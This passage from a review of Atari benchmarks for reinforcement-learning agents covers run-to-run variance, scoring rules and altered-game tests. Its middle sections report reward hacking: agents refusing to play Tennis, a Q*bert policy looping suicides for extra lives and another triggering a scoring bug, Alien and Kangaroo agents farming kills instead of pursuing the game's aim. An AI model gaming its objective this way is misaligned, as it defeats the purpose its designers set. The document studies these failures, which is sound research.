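With a 30-minute limit, the new rules lowered Rainbow's median by 1.6 percentage points. That is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow when both followed the same rules, so comparing agents across papers could make an improvement appear or disappear. The drop can't be attributed to sticky actions alone, because the retrained agent also had to choose from all 18 actions, received no signal when it lost a life, and ran on different code. Most games had only one run.

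World records are a demanding standard. Specialists set them, often over several hours of play, so they reflect stamina as well as skill. They show how much room for improvement remains, but an agent can fall far short of them and still play better than most people.

Part of the gap comes from how researchers train agents. Toromanoff and colleagues found that their agent learned to avoid strikes in Bowling. Reward clipping makes any positive reward worth 1, so the agent earns more by knocking the pins down one at a time.

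Later agents came much closer to the records. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) lists medians of about 25% to 51% for four of them, one of which trained for 10 billion frames.

### How much is luck?

Two runs of the same algorithm can produce quite different agents, because exploration and the network's starting weights are random. Since DQN, researchers have commonly made five runs or fewer because training takes so long. Five runs on about 50 games can take over 1,000 days on a single graphics processor.

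Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how much scores can vary from one set of runs to another. They trained five agents 100 times each on the 26 games of the Atari 100k test, then repeatedly drew small samples of runs and calculated each sample's median score across games. These medians showed what researchers might have reported with different runs.

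The medians varied so much that a reliable comparison would need 50 to 100 runs. Even with 100 runs each, two sets of runs of the same agent could differ by 20%. The agent DER was probably better than another agent, OTR, despite having a lower published score. The ranking also depended on the scoring rule. The published results for a third agent, CURL, used the highest scores reached rather than the final ones, and when Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it scored far higher than CURL.

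They recommend publishing a range of plausible values instead of a single number, and summarising results with the interquartile mean. To calculate it, researchers pool the scores from all games and runs, discard the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest. Take eight human-normalised scores:

0, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 1.3, 2, 30

The mean is 4.3, almost entirely because of the 30. The median is 0.45 and depends only on the two middle scores. The interquartile mean is (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 1.3) / 4 = 0.6. It uses more of the data than the median, so it varies less from one set of runs to another, and a single enormous score can't dominate it.

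But the interquartile mean also ignores the worst quarter of scores, so an agent could score zero in Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and several other hard games without changing it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore suggest also plotting the share of runs that exceed each score, which shows these failures.

### Small settings and the question of saturation

Better statistics can't make results comparable if two teams are unknowingly running different tests. Castro trained DQN with different settings and found that changing the frame skip, the number of stacked frames or the number of available actions could greatly alter its performance. In Phoenix, for example, the ALE can offer the agent only the eight actions that have distinct effects, instead of all 18.

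Results also depend on whether losing a life ends a training episode. Two widely used software libraries, CleanRL and StableBaselines3, end the episode by default, while Dopamine and Gymnasium do not, so researchers can change their results just by choosing a different library. Toromanoff and colleagues consider ending the episode an unfair advantage because it helps the agent learn to avoid dying, but Machado and colleagues cite evidence that it can make an agent worse.

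The choice of games also matters, as the comparison of DQN and Rainbow showed. Matthew Aitchison and colleagues tried to make small tests more dependable with Atari-5, a set of five games selected statistically to predict results on the full collection. Using it saves much computing, but the predictions could become less reliable if researchers start tuning their agents to those five games. Castro would prefer researchers to rely less on combined scores and to examine which games an agent improved on and why.

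This preference is also the basis of Castro's reply to the charge that the ALE is saturated. Castro accepts that the platform may have outlived its usefulness if the only aim is to play Atari games well, but argues that it is still valuable for understanding how agents learn. The games are varied and independently designed, and researchers now know them well. The reply is convincing for experiments like the one with the Brute, in which changing a single rule revealed something the scores had not shown, but it doesn't show that large gains in score remain.

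Castro's paper mistakenly gives the length of the standard 200-million-frame test as about 38 hours of play instead of 38 days.

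## Evidence from behaviour: reward hacking and altered games

Researchers can also watch how an agent gets its points. It may avoid playing because playing loses points, trigger a bug that awards points by accident, or collect points that the designers intended while neglecting the aim of the game. It may also play as intended but rely on the wrong cue, which researchers call shortcut learning.

Refusing to play, exploiting a bug and neglecting the aim are all forms of reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. In shortcut learning, by contrast, the agent earns its points properly but relies on a misleading cue. For example, an agent may return every ball in Pong but find the ball by looking at the opponent's paddle. Researchers can often spot reward hacking in a recording of ordinary play, but they usually have to alter the game to find a shortcut.

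### Refusing to play Tennis

Since the reward is the change in score, an agent can lose reward by playing badly. In the 2013 experiments, random play in Tennis averaged -24. The baseline that did nothing scored 0, higher than every learning agent. Bellemare and colleagues describe this as essentially refusing to play, and report the same pattern in Journey Escape and the basketball game Double Dunk.

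| Game | Random play | Best learner | Doing nothing | UCT search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | -24.0 | -0.1 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Double Dunk | -15.6 | -13.1 | 0 | 24.0 |
| Journey Escape | -18,202 | -8,441 | 0 | 7,683 |

UCT, which could try out moves in a perfect copy of the game, finished above zero in all three games (last column), so there were points to win.

The do-nothing baseline doesn't learn, so it didn't discover anything. The learning agents averaged between -0.1 and -0.2 in Tennis with all five feature sets, so they had learned to avoid losing points without learning to win any. Bellemare and colleagues explain that simple behaviour is enough to avoid losing a point, but winning one takes fairly elaborate behaviour. Refusing to serve would explain the scores, but they mention it only as something an agent could do and don't describe what the agents did on the court.

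The incentive is easy to work out. Suppose an agent wins one rally in ten, and each rally is worth a point either way. Its average reward per rally is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8

An agent that doesn't play scores 0. Playing scores higher only once the agent wins more than half its rallies, and an agent that has stopped playing gets no practice.

### Two strange ways to play Q*bert

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained neural networks on eight Atari games with an evolution strategy, a method from the 1970s. It doesn't estimate the value of actions as DQN does. It makes random changes to a network and keeps the ones that score well:

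1. It adds random noise to the network's 1.7 million weights, which produces 798 variants.
2. Each variant plays one episode.
3. It takes the best variants (50 in the main experiments) and averages their noise, with more weight on the higher scores.
4. It adds this average to the original weights and starts again.

Only the total score of an episode mattered, with no discounting or reward clipping. The team also let each episode continue after the agent lost a life, to allow strategies that spanned several lives, and one such strategy emerged in Q*bert.

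Enemies chase the player around the pyramid of cubes. One policy collected some points at the start and then stopped trying to finish the level. It waited until an enemy was right beside it and jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died too. The agent lost a life, but the points for killing the enemy were enough to earn an extra one, so it could keep repeating the trick.

The game was working normally when it awarded those points and that extra life. The agent learned that the points earned it the extra life, which it could use to earn the points again. It would have had no reason to learn this if its training episodes had ended with the first lost life.

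Another policy did find a malfunction. It completed the first level and then hopped between cubes in a seemingly random order. For reasons Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know, the game did not advance to the next round. The cubes began to blink and the score rose rapidly, reaching nearly a million points within the time limit.

The policy couldn't trigger the bug reliably. The team ran it 30 times with the same weights, varying only the starting conditions, and 22 runs scored low. The highest average in their Q*bert results is 263,242 points, with a standard deviation of 433,050, which is about what eight runs near a million and 22 poor ones would produce. Against the human reference in the first DQN paper, that average gives a human-normalised score of 14, which on its own would suggest that the agent was a brilliant Q*bert player.

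### Points at the expense of the game

The same team saw milder cases in two other games and attributed them to the lack of reward clipping, which let the agent favour whatever gave the most reward.

In Space Invaders, the best policy hit the mother ship, which occasionally crosses the top of the screen, with 100% accuracy. This is weak evidence of reward hacking, since the ship is a bonus target that players are meant to shoot. Alien is a clearer example. The player is supposed to destroy eggs scattered around a spaceship, but the agent concentrated on an item that makes the player temporarily invincible. It then went to where enemies appear and killed them as they arrived, although it could not tell when the invincibility ended.

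Clipping rewards does not solve the problem, because it can distort play in the other direction, as with the Bowling agent that learned to avoid strikes. Researchers have to choose between clipped rewards, which ignore the size of a prize, and unclipped rewards, which may make a side prize worth more than the main task.

Agents can also behave oddly because they play badly. In Seaquest, most of the evolved agents dived to the bottom of the sea and fired left and right until they ran out of oxygen. They scored far more than random play, and the method then had trouble finding a better strategy. The agents exploited no loophole, and they would have scored more by surfacing for air.

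Cases like these show that reward hacking can happen in Atari games, but not how often it does. Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran their evolution strategy on Q*bert 18 times, three times at each of six settings, and described two policies that they found particularly interesting. They didn't count how many of the 18 runs did something similar, and unusual behaviour is more likely to be publicised than normal play. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to define the behaviour in advance and then check every run, across many games and several learning methods. An evolution strategy may also find different loopholes from an agent like DQN, which explores one action at a time.

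### The wrong paddle in Pong

The best-understood shortcut in an Atari game comes from how Pong controls the opponent. The opponent's paddle moves up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a 2024 paper by Quentin Delfosse and colleagues, reported that agents use the paddle's height in this way.

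A common technique maps the parts of the screen that most influence an agent's decision. For Pong, these maps highlight the ball and both paddles, as expected of an agent that follows the ball. But they don't show how the agent uses this information, so they can't confirm that it follows the ball.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tests the shortcut directly using HackAtari, software that alters a running game by overwriting values in the console's memory. In the altered version of Pong, the opponent's paddle freezes whenever the ball travels towards the agent. The ball moves as before, so a player who follows it should have no trouble.

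DQN's average score fell from 19 to -15. PPO, a widely used method that adjusts the policy directly, fell from 18 to -15. IMPALA, which gathers experience from many copies of a game at once, fell only from 9 to 6, so not every agent depends heavily on the opponent's paddle. Two versions of PPO that saw the objects without the background still won, with 12 points.

### Easier games, lower scores

HackAtari contains more than 224 variations of 33 games. Most are meant to make a game easier, or at least no harder. Added difficulty could explain why an agent fails in a harder game, but not why it fails in a version of Freeway where the cars have stopped moving.

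The main comparison covers 15 games, each with one change. The agents had trained only on the originals, for 200 million frames with sticky actions. The human players were volunteers recruited online. Each had 10 to 15 minutes to practise one game, then played the original for 15 minutes and the altered version for another 15. According to the paper's appendix, 160 people completed the study and the analysis included 128, after excluding those who had stopped playing or had technical problems. The main text gives both 128 and 134, with no explanation for the larger number.

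These are average scores before and after the change:

| Game | Change | DQN | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Player coloured red | 92 → -2 | 94 → -3 | -3 → -1 |
| Freeway | Cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Pong | Opponent freezes | 19 → -15 | 9 → 6 | -15 → -12 |
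| Space Invaders | Shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |

People improved in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learn from the full image, lost more than half its performance in 10 of them.

The most striking case is Kangaroo, in which the player is a mother kangaroo climbing to her baby while monkeys attack her and throw coconuts. She gets points for punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching the baby. With the monkeys and coconuts removed, she can reach the baby safely, and people scored five times as much, but DQN, PPO and IMPALA scored almost nothing. The team says that agents in this game prioritise killing enemies over rescuing the child. If so, the agents neglect the aim in Kangaroo too. This was hidden by the original scores, because DQN's 9,669 points are about three times the usual human reference.

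In Breakout, DQN and PPO evidently depend on how the paddle and ball look. Both agents scored slightly more when the team turned all the bricks red, but when the paddle and ball were red, DQN's score dropped from 123 to 4 and PPO's from 391 to 4. The agents receive the game in greyscale, so the new colours changed only the brightness of their input.

### How much the comparison proves

The study measures change relative to each player's own starting point, after subtracting the score of random play:

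change = [(altered score − altered random score) − (original score − original random score)] / |original score − original random score|

Random play scores -20.6 in both versions of Pong. People improved from 5.4 points above random to 8.4, a gain of 55%, while IMPALA fell from 29.6 to 26.6, a loss of 10%. Both changes were three points, and IMPALA was still far ahead. The percentage change reflects adaptation to the new version and is a poor guide to overall skill. Across a wider set of 32 variations, IMPALA's interquartile mean score stayed above the usual expert human reference.

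Subtracting the random-play score can also produce odd results. The paper's tables suggest that one of IMPALA's ten large losses is Bowling, even though its raw score rose from 45 to 62. It counts as a loss because random play scored 90 in the altered version. In Asterix, people's scores rose fifteenfold, but the change also raised the point values, and random play scored nine times as much as before.

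The team picked changes on which most agents did worse and on which they expected people to do at least as well as before. Ten out of 15 is therefore not an estimate of how often IMPALA would fail on randomly altered games.

People always played the altered version last, so some of their improvement may come from practice. A beginner is still learning after half an hour with a new game, while an agent trained on 200 million frames may have little left to gain. A second group playing the original twice would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the alteration. Practice is unlikely to explain a fivefold gain in Kangaroo, but it could easily explain a three-point gain in Pong.

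In Ms. Pac-Man, by contrast, people did worse when the maze changed, losing 37% by the study's measure, compared with 87% for IMPALA. The team suggests that they may have been tired, since most people's scores had already slipped a little before the change, or that they had memorised safe routes which no longer worked. The second explanation would mean that people did a milder version of what the agents did. People also did slightly worse in Bank Heist, but that change is hard to call a simplification because it replaced two banks with police cars that chase the player.

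A drop in score on an altered game does not always prove that the agent had learned a shortcut. In Pong, researchers know which cue the agent used and why it worked, but in most of the other games they know only that the agent failed on images unlike those it had trained on. A network can fail on unfamiliar images without having relied on any one misleading cue.

### Agents that see objects

One possible remedy is to give the agent information about the objects on screen, such as their positions and sizes, instead of the raw picture. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* evaluates several such agents, all trained with PPO. The best of them, SCoBots, chooses its actions with a decision tree, a sequence of simple tests on the objects. Its performance fell by less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games.

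Object-based agents cope well with changes of colour. In Boxing, ordinary PPO's score fell from 99 to -1 when the player was coloured red, while a version that saw only the outlines of objects still scored 96. This advantage is real, but it comes partly from the designers removing colour from what the agent sees. The agents coped much less well with changes to how a game works. In Kangaroo without enemies, every object-based agent scored zero, because they could locate the ladder but had not learned to treat climbing it as a goal.

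### JAXtari

HackAtari can change only what the console keeps in its memory. It can remove the monkeys from Kangaroo, but it can't move the ladders, because their positions aren't stored there. For *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote 45 of the games from scratch as ordinary source code that runs on a graphics processor, so researchers can edit any rule. They can move the ladders, replace a coconut with a larger fireball, or take points away for punching.

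The rewrite is also fast. On a single graphics processor, a PPO agent that learns from the picture makes 100 million decisions in about half an hour on average. Testing many agents on many altered games, which used to take days, can fit into one working session.

Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on 15 of the rewritten games and tested them on altered versions without further training. Performance fell for most of the changes, including some that made a game easier and some that altered only its appearance. A few changes raised scores. Agents found the same shortcuts in Kangaroo and Bank Heist as they do in the ALE, which suggests that the shortcuts come from the design of the games rather than a quirk of the emulator.

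The results extend HackAtari's to more kinds of change but cover only one learning method. The agents trained for a fifth of the usual 200 million frames and without sticky actions, so longer or more varied training might have made them less fragile. Some of the available changes alter what the player is supposed to do, for instance by penalising kills, so a lower score there doesn't mean the agent misunderstood the original game. Delfosse and colleagues recommend reporting such changes separately from simplifications and changes of appearance.

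JAXtari is not an exact emulator, so the team took steps to keep it close to the original games. One language model extracted each game's rules from manuals and documentation, and a second compared those rules with the new code. People then played the two versions side by side. In Frostbite, where the player builds an igloo from blocks, pressing the button reverses the ice floe the player is standing on and removes one block from the igloo. The check found an undocumented exception: a finished igloo loses no blocks. A human player confirmed this in the original game.

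Small differences in timing, collisions and random events may remain between a rewritten game and the original, so researchers can't expect a policy trained in one version to work in the other. Bugs like the one in Q*bert are especially easy to lose in a rewrite because no manual describes them. Researchers who want to know whether agents exploit such bugs still need the original games.
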